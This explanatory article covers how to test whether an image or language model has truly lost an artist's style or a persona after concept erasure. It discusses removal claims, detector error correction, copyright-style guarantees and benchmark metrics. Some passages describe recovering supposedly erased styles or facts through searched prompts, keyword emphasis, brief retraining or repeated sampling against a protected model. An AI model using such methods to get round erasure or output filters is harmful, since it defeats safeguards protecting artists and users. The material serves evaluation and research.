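# How to verify that a model can no longer produce a style or a persona

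## What it means for a model to lose a style

Concept erasure, or unlearning, means changing a trained generative model so that it stops producing a chosen concept while keeping its other abilities. The concept can be an object, a celebrity's face, a company logo or a style. Styles include a painter's manner, a novelist's voice and a chatbot's persona, which is a settled way of treating users, such as flattering them. Some of the pressure to remove styles comes from artists. A large group of them sued Stability AI, the developer of the image model Stable Diffusion, alleging that its models replicated their styles (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2024, *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*). A developer who responds by editing the model will usually make a *removal claim*, which states that the model no longer produces the *target style* under stated conditions. What this claim means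 depends on how the style got into the model and what the developer then did.

### How models pick up styles

A text-to-image diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. Its developers add random noise to captioned images and train a network to predict that noise from the noisy image and its caption. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts part of the noise it predicts, often over about fifty steps, until an image remains. A text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers, and cross-attention layers let those numbers influence each region of the picture. Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues (2024) note in *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models* that the training images come from across the web. Many of the captions name an artist, so the network learns to associate "Van Gogh" with thick strokes and certain yellows and blues, although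 nobody wrote such a rule. This association is stored somewhere in the weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

A language model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Predicting a novelist's sentences well requires some knowledge of that novelist's vocabulary and rhythm. A user can later draw on that knowledge by naming the author, pasting in samples, or fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on the author's books. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared passages of up to 450 words that 2024 models and trained writers produced in imitation of 50 acclaimed authors. Readers chose the more faithful passage without knowing its source. When the models were only prompted, expert readers strongly preferred the human imitations (odds ratio 0.16, where 1 means no preference). After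 fine-tuning on an author's complete works, the same readers strongly preferred the models' passages (8.16). The median cost was $81 per author. A chatbot's persona mostly comes from a later stage of training, in which developers reward some kinds of reply over others.

### What erasure changes

To stop a model from producing a style, a developer can edit its weights, or leave them unchanged and steer each generation as it happens. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) distinguishes both approaches from two older methods: retraining on cleaned data, which is expensive, and filtering the outputs, which is easy to bypass.

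Erased Stable Diffusion, which Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced, shows how a weight edit works. Write ε(x) for the noise that the original model predicts in a half-finished picture x without a prompt, and ε(x, c) for its prediction when the prompt names the concept c. The difference between them is the pull that the words exert on the picture. Ordinary generation exaggerates this pull. The edit reverses it, by training the model to answer the name with

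ε(x) − η[ε(x, c) − ε(x)]

where η sets the strength. The words "Van Gogh" now push the picture away from Van Gogh.

What a model loses depends largely on which weights the developer trains. When Gandikota and colleagues changed only the cross-attention layers, Van Gogh's style disappeared from images whose prompts named him, while other painters' styles mostly survived. When they changed the remaining layers, traces of Van Gogh also vanished from images in other artists' styles. So "the model has lost Van Gogh" can mean that his name no longer produces the style, or that the style itself has become harder to produce. Many recent methods still focus on the name and related terms. *VisualErase* (2026) describes them as redirecting prompts related to the target toward other concepts, which leaves open whether the model can still produce the style.

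*SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) sorts unlearning methods for language models by intention. Some aim to remove the material, for example by running the training procedure in reverse on the text to be forgotten. Others may leave the material encoded in the model and only restrict its behaviour, by training it to refuse, scrambling its internal representations or blocking certain words at the output. The survey covers facts and training data, and its ideal is a model retrained without the offending documents. That ideal is hard to apply to styles, because nobody can list every document that carries a style. Even a complete list would not be enough, as *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) shows with CommonCanvas, an image model that can generate Mickey Mouse although its only training pictures of him were personal photographs.

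A filter or refusal changes nothing in the model. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Halts Studio Ghibli-Style Images Trend*, OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-4o's image generator describes a refusal that triggers when a user asks for the style of a living artist. For the later ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI describes classifiers that screen both the request and the finished picture. Such a system may well keep a style from users, but it doesn't support any claim about what the underlying model can produce.

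### Crisp and diffuse targets

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) tested erasure on ten objects, including a parachute, and on the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* A parachute is a crisp target because two observers will seldom disagree about whether one is in the picture, and an ordinary image classifier can detect it. Van Gogh's style is a diffuse target, as are a novelist's voice and a flattering persona.

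Style is a matter of degree. Somepalli and colleagues define it as the global characteristics of an image that people identify with an artist or movement, and they measure it on a continuous scale. After inspecting outputs for 96 artists, they proposed that a similarity below 0.5 indicates that the artist's style is absent and one above 0.8 strongly indicates that it is present. Scores in between are inconclusive. These characteristics also belong to a body of work more than to any one piece, so a single swirling sky is not enough to establish Van Gogh's style, just as a single compliment is not enough to establish a flattering persona.

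Some evidence suggests that styles are diffuse inside the model as well. In *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification*, Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) transplanted the 16 cross-attention layers of erased models into the original one at a time and recorded how much each layer weakened the target. They computed how evenly the effect was shared, on a scale where 1 means that all layers contribute equally. Styles scored 0.702, objects 0.635 and celebrities 0.229, which corresponds to roughly eleven, ten and four equally contributing layers. The gap between styles and objects is modest, and the celebrity score was measured differently, with a face recogniser. Still, the results fit the suggestion in *Empty SPACE* (2026) that objects occupy a particular part of an image while a style runs through all of it, in colour temperature, tone and brushwork.

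Similar styles overlap, too. Lu and colleagues ask whether erasing Van Gogh's style should also remove Edvard Munch's, and they have no answer. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI blocks artist names in image prompts but allows studio styles* that OpenAI's policy was to block the styles of individual living artists but permit broader studio styles. Studio Ghibli's co-founder Hayao Miyazaki was alive at the time, and his style seems hard to separate from the studio's.

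A user can also ask for a style without naming it. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Concept is More Than a Word*, argue that a keyword is only one of many ways to express a concept. Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025), in *EMMA*, a benchmark for erasure methods, request Van Gogh's style by describing scenes of Arles and Saint-Rémy, impasto brushwork and vibrating complementary colours. The name hardly matters for a persona, since users don't ask a chatbot to be a flatterer, but it may flatter them when they share a poem.

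### Four removal claims

"The model no longer produces this style" can mean at least four things, in rising order of strength.

| Claim | What it asserts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-use claim | The style does not appear under ordinary prompts | A plain request that yields the style |
| Any-input claim | The style appears under no input | One input, however contrived, that yields it |
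| Relearning claim | The style does not return after brief retraining | A few examples that quickly restore it |
| No-trace claim | The weights hold no usable trace of the style | Any method that recovers the style from what the weights retain |

Evidence for a weaker claim does not establish a stronger one, though authors have sometimes written as if it did. Gandikota and colleagues tested style removal with prompts that named the artist, which is evidence about ordinary use, but they stated that users could not circumvent the erasure even with access to the weights. Lu and colleagues later searched for and found inputs that recovered concepts from models edited this way. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a 2025 study of six unlearning methods, reports a similar result for facts in language models, where emphasising keywords in the prompt recovered much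 of the supposedly forgotten knowledge.

Definitions of success differ just as widely. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) requires that no prompt containing the target's name yield identifiable evidence of the target, so its definition does not cover prompts that describe the target without naming it. Lu and colleagues define ideal removal as no generation "under any circumstances" and no residual knowledge, which combines the any-input claim with the no-trace claim.

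Read literally, the any-input and relearning claims would fail even for a model that never had the style. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes an image generator that can take pictures as inputs and transform them. A user could give such a system a painting by an artist absent from its training data and get back an image in that artist's style. The any-input claim therefore has to exclude inputs that supply the style themselves. A capable model can also learn an unfamiliar voice from enough examples, so retraining counts against the relearning claim only if the style returns faster than a comparable model without it would learn it.

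Different people need different claims. An illustrator whose clients might type her name into a hosted service gets most of what she wants from the ordinary-use claim. If the weights are public, she needs the relearning claim, because anyone can retrain the model. For a developer, a filter can be enough for a hosted product, but a user who downloads the model can remove it. A US court in a copyright case would ask whether particular outputs are substantially similar in expression to particular works. Bogen and colleagues add that it may matter whether somebody needed atypical, adversarial prompting to obtain those outputs, and that suppression would probably not satisfy a statute that requires deleting training data. Safety evaluators have reason to press for the any-input and no-trace claims, at least where a persona could do harm, because a persona that is absent from ordinary conversations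 may appear under conditions that nobody tested.

### The parts of a test

Suppose a developer says that Stable Diffusion has lost Van Gogh's style. To check this, someone first has to choose prompts. Wei and colleagues use the artist's name, the name with other words attached, and short and long descriptions that omit the name, and they generate 30 images for each prompt. Any set of prompts is only a sample, so finding no trace of the style in the images doesn't prove that the model can't produce it.

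A *detector* is any procedure, automated or human, that decides whether an output shows the target style. Wei and colleagues use a classifier trained on 129 art styles. Detectors for prose are difficult to design, because the multiple-choice questions common in unlearning research can test what a model knows about an author but not whether it writes like that author. Many detectors need a *reference set* of genuine works for comparison. Somepalli and colleagues convert an artist's paintings into lists of numbers that are similar for similar styles, then average those lists into a prototype. *Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) first checks that the artist has an identifiable style, since otherwise there is no style to copy or remove.

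The tester must also choose a threshold, the score at which an output counts as showing the style. One way to set it is to score the work of a similar human artist. Gandikota and colleagues did this in their user study, where people rated real works by Kirbi Fagan for similarity to those of Kelly McKernan. If an edited model's pictures are no closer to McKernan's than Fagan's are, it would be hard to argue that they still show McKernan's style.

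*Control styles* are styles the model should still be able to produce after the target style is removed. Testing them shows whether the removal also damaged other styles, since a model that can no longer produce any recognisable style will also fail to produce Van Gogh's. In tests by Wei and colleagues, Erased Stable Diffusion had the best score for removing art styles by name, but the share of images in which the classifier recognised similar control styles fell from 68.7% to 20.0%.

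The last part is a baseline, which requires running the same test on the unedited model. Wei and colleagues report the percentage of images in which the detector fails to find the target, so a high number looks like successful erasure. Before any editing, Stable Diffusion 1.4 scores 32.2% when the prompt names the art style and 89.1% when a long description replaces the name. For celebrities, it scores 92.5% on long descriptions. An edited model that scores 95.5% on long descriptions of art styles is about six points above the unedited model.

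If the original model could never imitate an artist, the edited model's failure to do so doesn't show that the edit removed anything. This is possible for most artists. Verma and colleagues compared how often art styles occur in Stable Diffusion's training data with how well the models imitate them, and found that imitation begins at between 112 and 241 images, depending on the model and the group of styles. Van Gogh had about 213,000 images, but the models may never have learned to imitate an illustrator with only thirty. The thresholds are estimates from existing models, without any retraining, and counting by name can mislead. For example, the painter Gustav Adolf Mossa appeared under his full name in 19 images and under "Mossa" in 15,850. Testing the unedited model is therefore safer than counting captions. For writers, whether the original model could imitate a style also depends on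 who judges. In a study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, experts had a significant preference between the prompted models' imitations and the human ones, but general readers did not.

### Validity, false passes and false alarms

A test is *valid* for a removal claim to the extent that its result depends on whether the claim is true, so the same test can be valid for one claim and useless for another. A hundred prompts that name Van Gogh, for example, provide decent evidence about whether a model produces his style in ordinary use, but almost none about whether its weights still encode that style.

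A *false pass* is a result that reports removal although the model can still produce the style. This happens when the prompts are too weak to elicit the style, the threshold is too high, or the detector misses the style. A *false alarm* is a result that reports the style is present when the model has lost it. For example, Wei and colleagues' long description of Van Gogh mentions sunflowers and cypress trees, and a detector that associates those subjects with him could flag a picture of sunflowers in no particular style. Raising the threshold will prevent some false alarms but cause more false passes. Testers can usually avoid this tradeoff for an object such as a parachute by looking at the picture, but people looking at the same picture can disagree about whether it shows a given style.

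## What can be proved or inferred about an absence

Suppose a tester generates 1,000 pictures with an edited model and finds Van Gogh's style in none of them. The model may have lost the style, or it may still produce it so rarely that it didn't appear in those 1,000 pictures. The tester can use statistics to put an upper limit on how often the model produces the style, at least for the kind of prompt tested.

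### Finding none in a thousand

If none of n independent outputs shows the style, the 95% upper bound on the share of outputs that show it is close to 3/n, provided n is more than about thirty. If that share is p, the chance that all n outputs lack the style is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Medical researchers use it to put an upper bound on the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial suffered.

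For 1,000 clean pictures the bound is 0.3%. For thirty pictures, the number that Wei and colleagues generate per prompt, it is about 10%.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked when they report a count of zero. If the detector catches only 73% of the pictures that show the style, finding none limits 0.73p to 0.3%, so p, the true rate of such pictures, could be as high as 0.41%. A service that makes ten million images a year from similar prompts could then produce up to about 41,000 in Van Gogh's style without contradicting the test.

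### Correcting for the detector

Most detectors will flag something, and some of what they flag will be false alarms. Write q for the share of outputs that the detector flags, s for the share of genuine cases that it catches, and f for the share of style-free outputs that it flags by mistake. The flagged outputs are a mixture of both kinds, so q = ps + (1 − p)f. Solving for p gives

p = (q − f)/(s − f)

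*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives this correction for medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers, and estimates the error rates from a separate calibration set.

If a detector with s = 0.73 and f = 0.05 flags 60 of 1,000 pictures, the corrected rate is (0.06 − 0.05)/(0.73 − 0.05), or about 1.5%, and most of the 60 are false alarms. If f is 4% instead, the estimate roughly doubles to 2.9%, and if f is 6%, it falls to zero. Small errors in f matter most when the rate is near zero, as it is in removal claims, so a tester needs many style-free pictures to measure f. Those pictures should show the same subjects as the test pictures, because a detector may well raise more false alarms over sunflowers than over parking lots.

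The correction fails when s equals f, because the detector then flags pictures with and without the style equally often. As the two rates approach each other, errors in measuring them have a larger effect, in proportion to 1/(s − f). *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that using the same error rates for two models can bias a comparison between them. This problem can arise in an erasure test if the tester measures s on the original model's vivid imitations, then applies it to an edited model whose imitations are fainter. Suppose 10% of the edited model's pictures are faint Van Goghs and the detector catches 30% of those, with no false alarms. It then flags 3% of the pictures, and dividing by 0.73, the s measured on the original model, gives 4.1%, less than half the true rate.

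### A user who searches

All of these figures are averages over the prompts the tester sampled. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 produces the style every time and the rest never do. The average rate is 0.01%, and a test of 1,000 random prompts will miss the style about nine times in ten. But a user who finds a working prompt can produce the style every time and can post the prompt online.

Such a user changes the wording after each failure and keeps whatever brings the picture closer, so her prompts aren't a random sample. *Missing data as data* notes that reports of no burglary are stronger evidence when they come from 99% of a city's residents. A count of zero would likewise be stronger evidence if it covered nearly every possible input, but nobody can test that many prompts. Sampling can therefore support the ordinary-use claim if the prompts resemble real ones, but it gives almost no support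 to the any-input claim. If each picture has a 0.3% chance of showing the style, even an unskilled user who makes 1,000 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success.

### Rebuilding a style from its parts

Arguably, any capable model can still produce an erased style on some input, whatever the tests find. Van Gogh's style, for example, combines a kind of brushwork, a palette and a range of subjects, among other features. Other painters share each of these features, so an erasure that spares the control styles has to leave them in place. Image models can combine features on request, so a user who asks for the right ones together should get the style back.

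Bogen and colleagues offer indirect support by pointing out that a developer can delete every record of a phone number from the training data and the model may still generate it from what it has learned about phone numbers in general. To stop a model from producing Spiderman, a developer might have to remove comic books, spiders, red, blue and the human form.

A phone number, however, is just its digits in order. The argument applies to styles only if a style is just a set of features that a user can list, which is doubtful. A painter might use thick and thin paint equally often, and warm and cool colours equally often, but use warm colours exactly where the paint is thick. A model told to vary the paint and the colours independently will produce four combinations, two of which this painter never uses. The rule that connects the features is part of the style, though a user who has noticed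 it can put it in the prompt. So a style is more than its describable parts only where it depends on regularities that nobody has put into words, or that the model cannot follow even when somebody does. Even then, a user who recognises the style can generate many pictures and keep the closest.

The available evidence suggests that descriptions capture only part of a style. Even before any erasure, Wei and colleagues' long descriptions produced art styles far less often than the names did, though this may be partly because an old model follows long prompts badly. For prose, Chakrabarty and colleagues found a gap between prompted and fine-tuned models, which suggests that much of an author's voice doesn't fit into a prompt. An instruction to agree with the user and praise everything, however, covers most of a flattering persona, and a useful chatbot has to be able to agree and praise.

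When a description brings a style back, the model may have recalled the style as a whole rather than assembled it from parts. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, asked the image generator Midjourney for "an adventurous archaeologist with a whip and a fedora". The pictures resembled Indiana Jones, down to the stubble, the brown jacket and the pouch slung from his shoulder, none of which the prompt mentioned. The description had evidently triggered an association that the model already held. If a model that had supposedly lost Van Gogh's style also added features of it that the prompt left out, that would be evidence that the erasure had failed. A model without the style could still combine the features a user listed, so counting the unlisted features that appear in the output is one way to tell the two cases apart.

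The personal photographs in CommonCanvas's training data showed the whole of Mickey Mouse, so its pictures of him are not a case of recombination either. A direct test of recombination would be to train a model on pictures that each have only one of an artist's features, then prompt it for all of them at once.

### A model that never saw the works

If a capable model can sometimes produce a style it was never taught, requiring total absence is too strict. The usual alternative is to compare the edited model with one trained from scratch without the artist's works. Suppose a model trained without Van Gogh's works produces a Van Gogh-like picture 2% of the time when a prompt describes his manner. If the edited model also does so 2% of the time, the edit has worked as well as could be expected. A rate of 0% probably means the edit also removed something the model learned from other painters.

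Unlearning researchers often call retraining a model without the target data the "gold standard". Bogen and colleagues put the term in quotation marks because the method has limits. Even after all of Van Gogh's paintings are removed, the training data may still contain work by his imitators, photographs of museum visitors in front of his canvases, and captions that describe his technique.

Bogen and colleagues therefore hold that removing data and suppressing outputs cannot substitute for each other. A filter needs some of the knowledge it is supposed to keep from users, because it has to recognise Spiderman to block him. An illustrator may want her pictures out of the training data or may want the imitations to stop, and a developer could do either without doing the other.

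The baseline also depends on what the developer leaves out of the training data. Bogen and colleagues ask whether removing Spiderman should extend to photographs of people in Halloween costumes. For Van Gogh, the developer has to decide whether to remove his imitators, and then whether to remove painters he only influenced. A baseline that keeps the imitators will produce the style more often, which makes it easier for an edited model to match. Two models trained on the same data can also give noticeably different outputs for the same prompt, so a single retrained model is an unreliable baseline. For the largest models, retraining even once is often prohibitively expensive.

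### Guarantees by comparison

The comparison with a never-trained model can also serve as a mathematical guarantee. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, call theirs near access-freeness. For a copyrighted work C, let safe_C be a model trained without access to C. In the strict version of the definition, a model is k-near access-free if, for every such work, every prompt x and every output y,

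probability of y given x ≤ 2ᵏ × (probability of y given x under safe_C)

Because this holds for each output, it also holds for any set of outputs, such as all those that closely resemble C. If the safe model would copy C once in a billion attempts, a k of 10 limits the real model to about once in a million.

Vyas and colleagues build such a model by dividing the training data so that each copyrighted work falls into only one half, then training a model on each half. The combined model gives every output a probability proportional to the smaller of the two models' probabilities. Only one of the two models is likely to produce a memorised painting, so the combined model almost never does, but it can still produce what both models learned.

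If an artist's paintings are spread over both halves, the style survives. A model could satisfy the guarantee for every Van Gogh painting and still imitate his style. Vyas and colleagues intend this. They take C to be a single artwork, not an artist's collected works, because nobody can copyright a style.

One could put all of an artist's works into the same half and treat them as C. The inequality would still hold, but it is useful only when the safe model almost never produces the output in question. If the safe model, which never trained on C, produces the style 2% of the time on some prompt, a k of 6 allows the real model 64 times that rate, or 128%, which is no limit.

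The guarantee does not rule out copying even for single works. Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proved that a near access-free model can let users copy its training data word for word. In one proof, a safe model answers every prompt with a fair coin flip, while the real model answers prompt number j with a coin slightly biased towards the jth bit of the training data. Any single answer is almost equally likely under both models, so k is tiny. But a user who repeats each prompt often enough and takes the majority answer can reconstruct the entire dataset.

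Cohen's other proof concerns the method of two halves, where k varies with the prompt. Suppose one model returns a memorised book whenever the prompt lists the book's ideas, and the other gives that book a tiny but nonzero probability. Every other output has zero probability under the first model, so the combined model returns the book with certainty. The theorem still holds, but k for that prompt is so large that the bound doesn't restrict the output.

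Cohen devised these models for the proofs, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce them. But Cohen also discusses an experiment in which Li, Shen and Kawaguchi attacked an image model protected by a variant of the method. They prompted it repeatedly and kept the picture closest to a target work. This raised the success rate from 0.40% for a single attempt to 13.64% with the work's original caption as the prompt, and from 8.52% to 77.36% with optimised prompts. Because the variant departs from the published algorithm, Cohen treats the result as strong evidence of a weakness in the method, not as a refutation.

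Cohen's alternative takes the user into account. A user is blameless if she would be very unlikely to copy a work when using a model trained without that work or anything derived from it. Cohen's definition guarantees that such a user is also unlikely to copy the work when using the real model. The comparison with a model that lacks the work suggests how the any-input claim can exclude inputs that supply the style themselves. An input counts against the edited model only if it would not have produced the style from a model that never learned it.

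The proof that such a guarantee is achievable is harder to apply to a style. It requires differentially private training, in which adding or removing one training item can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε. It also requires that the training data contain no more than one item derived from any copyrighted work, counting the work itself, but a style runs through an artist's whole output. If ten paintings in the data carry the style, the limit rises to e^(10ε), which is about 22,000 for ε = 1, compared with 2.7 for a single painting. Cohen also concedes that nobody, including the user, can check whether a user is blameless.

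Lee and colleagues object to near access-freeness on legal grounds, arguing that copying a work is no more excusable because one would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. An illustrator could make a similar objection to the never-trained baseline. If clients can get her style for free, it hardly matters to her that the model could have learned it from her imitators.

### Defining similarity

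Lee and colleagues also doubt that proofs of this kind are possible. A proof needs a formal definition, and there is no widely accepted one for substantial similarity, the standard US courts use to decide whether one work copies too much protected expression from another. Style has no widely accepted formal definition either.

Near access-freeness partly avoids this problem. Its inequality holds for every set of outputs, so it holds under every definition of similarity. Cohen's theorems also leave the definition open. But a developer who wants to conclude that copies are rare must know that the safe model rarely makes them. Someone then has to decide what counts as a copy, or as a Van Gogh, and look for it in the safe model's outputs, which again requires a detector and is subject to all its errors.

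Scheffler, Tromer and Varia (2022), in *Formalizing Human Ingenuity*, propose a definition. They ask how much easier it is to make the disputed work with the original than without it. Each side in a lawsuit writes a computer program that outputs the disputed work. Both programs may use agreed background material, such as facts, older works and the unprotected parts of the original, but only the plaintiff's may also use the original itself. A program's cost is its length in bits plus the logarithm of its running time, and the similarity is

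(cost using the background alone) − (cost using the background and the original)

The measured similarity is near zero if the original doesn't help to produce the second work, and for an exact copy it is roughly the full effort of producing the work from the background. Scheffler and colleagues apply the test to a telephone directory that had 1,309 entries identical to a rival's. Names and numbers are facts, which count as background, so a program with access to the rival's directory needs about as much effort as one without it. The measured similarity is therefore close to zero, which agrees with the Supreme Court's finding that the directory did not infringe.

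One could adapt this into a test of style by treating an artist's collected works as the original and an edited model's picture as the disputed work. The test would also make precise the question of whether a style is more than its describable parts. If the background included a written list of the style's features, any further saving from the works would measure what the list leaves out.

The test would be hard to use. No algorithm can find the simplest program in general, so the result depends on the programs that the two sides can write. Scheffler and colleagues set no cutoff for "too similar", and they acknowledge that the measure becomes unreliable when both programs are very complex, as programs that output a detailed painting probably would be. A party could also cheat by splitting the disputed work into two random-looking strings that add up to it and hiding them in the background.

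The greater difficulty for styles is that both sides must agree on the background before they start. In a copyright case, the background would include style, because the law doesn't protect it. Both programs would then have access to it, and a pure imitation of Van Gogh's style would score close to zero. To measure style, a tester would have to remove it from the background, after first deciding which features are Van Gogh's and which he shared with other painters of his time.

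A developer can avoid the question by letting a classifier define the style. If a filter discards every picture that the classifier scores above 0.5, the system provably never releases a picture that scores above 0.5. But a convincing Van Gogh that scores 0.4 will still reach the user.

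## Benchmarks that score image models after erasure

Researchers usually support a claim that an image model has lost a style with automated scores for the target style and some control styles. Most of the published evidence comes from five measures: CLIP score, LPIPS, FID, trained style classifiers and, more recently, general multimodal models prompted to identify a style. A model can score well on most of these merely because it has become worse at making images.

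### CLIP score

CLIP is a pair of networks, one for pictures and one for text, trained on captioned images to give a picture and its caption similar lists of numbers. The CLIP score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, usually multiplied by 100. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* tests each style on 100 pictures generated from the prompt "a painting in the style of" plus the style's name, and counts a lower score as better erasure. No particular score means the style is absent, so a tester has to compare the edited model's score with the original's.

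*Semantic Surgery* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for removing 100 artists' styles at once from Stable Diffusion 1.4, with another 100 artists' styles as controls. Its figures for several older methods come from an earlier paper.

| Model | CLIP score, erased artists | CLIP score, retained artists | Retained minus erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 29.63 | 28.90 | −0.73 |
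| Concept ablation | 29.26 | 28.54 | −0.72 |
| ESD-u | 19.66 | 19.55 | −0.11 |
| MACE | 22.59 | 28.58 | 5.99 |
| Semantic Surgery | 20.75 | 28.84 | 8.09 |

ESD-u, the version of Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) that trains the layers outside cross-attention, is the best method if only the erased artists are considered. Its score for them fell by 9.97 points, but its score for the retained artists fell by 9.35, so the low score reflects damage to artists' styles in general. Xiong and colleagues use the last column as an overall measure. It is near zero for both ESD-u and concept ablation, which changed almost nothing, so a poor result there doesn't identify what went wrong.

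On 30,000 ordinary captions, ESD-u scored 27.76, against 31.34 for the original model. It could evidently follow most prompts, and its failure seems concentrated on requests for an artist's style. A tester who used only ordinary captions would have missed most of the damage. Semantic Surgery has the best balance, but it subtracts the artist's name from the encoded prompt without changing the weights, so its scores are not evidence of what the weights can produce.

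A prompt often includes a subject as well as a style, and CLIP scores the two together. Pham and colleagues give the example "a work of art of a fox in the style of Kelly McKernan". Suppose one edited model produces a plain photograph of a fox, and another produces an image that is unmistakably in McKernan's style but has no fox. The photograph could easily get the higher score, and a tester relying on the scores would conclude that the second model had lost more of the style.

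CLIP scores can also conflict with more direct ratings of likeness. When Pham and colleagues removed ten celebrities, CLIP's image-to-image similarity was lower for a method called AGE (60.7) than for ESD (66.0), which suggested that AGE had erased them more thoroughly. A multimodal model's ratings of the likenesses gave the opposite ranking, with 18.8 for AGE and 11.8 for ESD. AGE had also done more damage to the model's images of celebrities it should have kept, which may explain its low CLIP score.

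### LPIPS and FID

LPIPS measures the difference between two pictures by running both through an image-recognition network and adding up the differences between the network's internal activations, using weights its designers fitted to human judgements of similarity. *TEA* (2026) uses it to compare pictures from the original and edited models. Erasure succeeds if the LPIPS difference is large for prompts that name the target artist and small for prompts that name other artists.

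LPIPS measures how much a picture changed, whatever the change was, so a large distance doesn't show that the style is gone. If the original model painted a village in Van Gogh's style and the edited model paints a cypress in the same style, the distance can be large. Blur or a different layout will also raise it. Papers also differ in which images they compare. The appendix to *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* describes the target distance as the distance from the artist's real works, and almost any picture of a new subject will be far from those.

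FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares two sets of pictures. A network converts every picture into a list of numbers, and the tester computes each set's mean μ and its covariance Σ, which records how the numbers vary together. Then

FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Researchers mostly use FID to look for damage, by comparing a model's pictures for ordinary captions with real photographs. A value close to the original model's counts as success. In the test with 100 artists, a method called UCE raised FID from 14.04 to 77.72, which suggests serious harm. ESD-u raised it only to 17.07, despite what it did to the retained artists.

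Comparing generated paintings with photographs can also be misleading. Wei and colleagues compared images generated from art-style prompts with 40,504 everyday photographs from the COCO dataset. ESD improved FID from 111.1 to 86.4, the best result of any method they tried, but the share of images in which their classifier recognised randomly chosen control styles fell from 67.5% to 31.3%. A model that responded to requests for paintings with more photographic images would produce both results.

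### Classifiers

A style classifier gives each picture a score for every style on its list. Top-1 accuracy is the share of pictures for which the correct style ranks first, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which it ranks among the first five. After erasure, both should be low for the target style and high for the control styles. Top-5 is the stricter test of erasure because it also catches pictures in which the target, such as Van Gogh's style, ranks second. With 129 styles on the list, random guessing would give a top-5 accuracy of about 4%.

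Such a classifier has to choose a label from its list, even when a picture shows none of the items on it. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) found in *UNLEARNCANVAS* that after ESD had removed an object, their classifier mostly labelled the new pictures "Sea" or "Trees", because they contained no clear object and looked vaguely like waves or trees. This measure counted those labels as successful erasure.

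Classifiers also make more mistakes on generated images than on real ones. Zhang and colleagues tested a style classifier trained on WikiArt, a collection of artists' works. It correctly labeled 85.4% of real test images but only 56.7% of images from a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.0. Some of the generated images may not have shown the intended style, which could explain part of the drop.

Erasure may make classifiers less accurate. Wei and colleagues labelled pictures by hand and compared the labels with the output of three object classifiers. Agreement was at least 96% on the original model's pictures, but averaged 68%, 51% and 37% on those from edited models. The comparison isn't quite fair, because only the edited models received indirect prompts. They also report no such check for styles. Still, the results are a reason not to apply error rates measured on the original model to edited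 ones.

A general multimodal model can judge a style without special training. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* counts erasure as successful when GPT-5 rarely identifies the erased artist's style and still identifies the other artists' styles correctly. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses a smaller model, InternVL2.5-8B. The judge receives three pictures that the original model made from a prompt, then the edited model's picture for the same prompt, and answers whether the last one shows the target. Its instructions are to answer "idk" if the resemblance is only partial, so faint imitations may not be counted.

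This detector caught 82.5% of genuine cases and wrongly flagged 4.7% of other pictures, but Moon and colleagues measured those rates on five art movements, while their benchmark concerns individual painters. The detector can also respond to a picture's subject. For a prompt that asked for Édouard Manet sitting at an outdoor café, it accepted the three reference pictures because each showed a bearded man whose build and clothes fitted portrayals of Manet. It could therefore accept similar pictures from a model that had lost Manet's style but could still draw a bearded man.

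### Style results and object results

Before UnlearnCanvas, there was little quantitative evidence about style removal. Zhang and colleagues reviewed ten earlier papers, seven of which tried to remove styles. Only one of the seven gave figures for whether the style was gone, and none gave figures for whether the model kept its other abilities. WikiArt's pictures have no object labels, so a tester can't use them to check whether a model that no longer produces Van Gogh's style can still draw a horse.

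Zhang and colleagues built a dataset that pairs every style with every object. They took 20 photographs of each of 20 objects and used a commercial service, Fotor, to render each photograph in 60 styles, producing 24,000 stylised pictures. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on these, then removed one style or object at a time. Three of their seven metrics are classification rates, which measure how often prompts for the target fail to produce it, how often the model still produces other concepts of the same kind, and how often it still produces concepts of the other kind. The other four are FID, running time, memory and storage.

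The benchmark's own classifier identified the style in 98% of the fine-tuned model's pictures, far more than the WikiArt classifier did. However, the benchmark's styles are more clearly defined than a real painter's, because the service treats every photograph in much the same way, whereas a painter's style varies from work to work.

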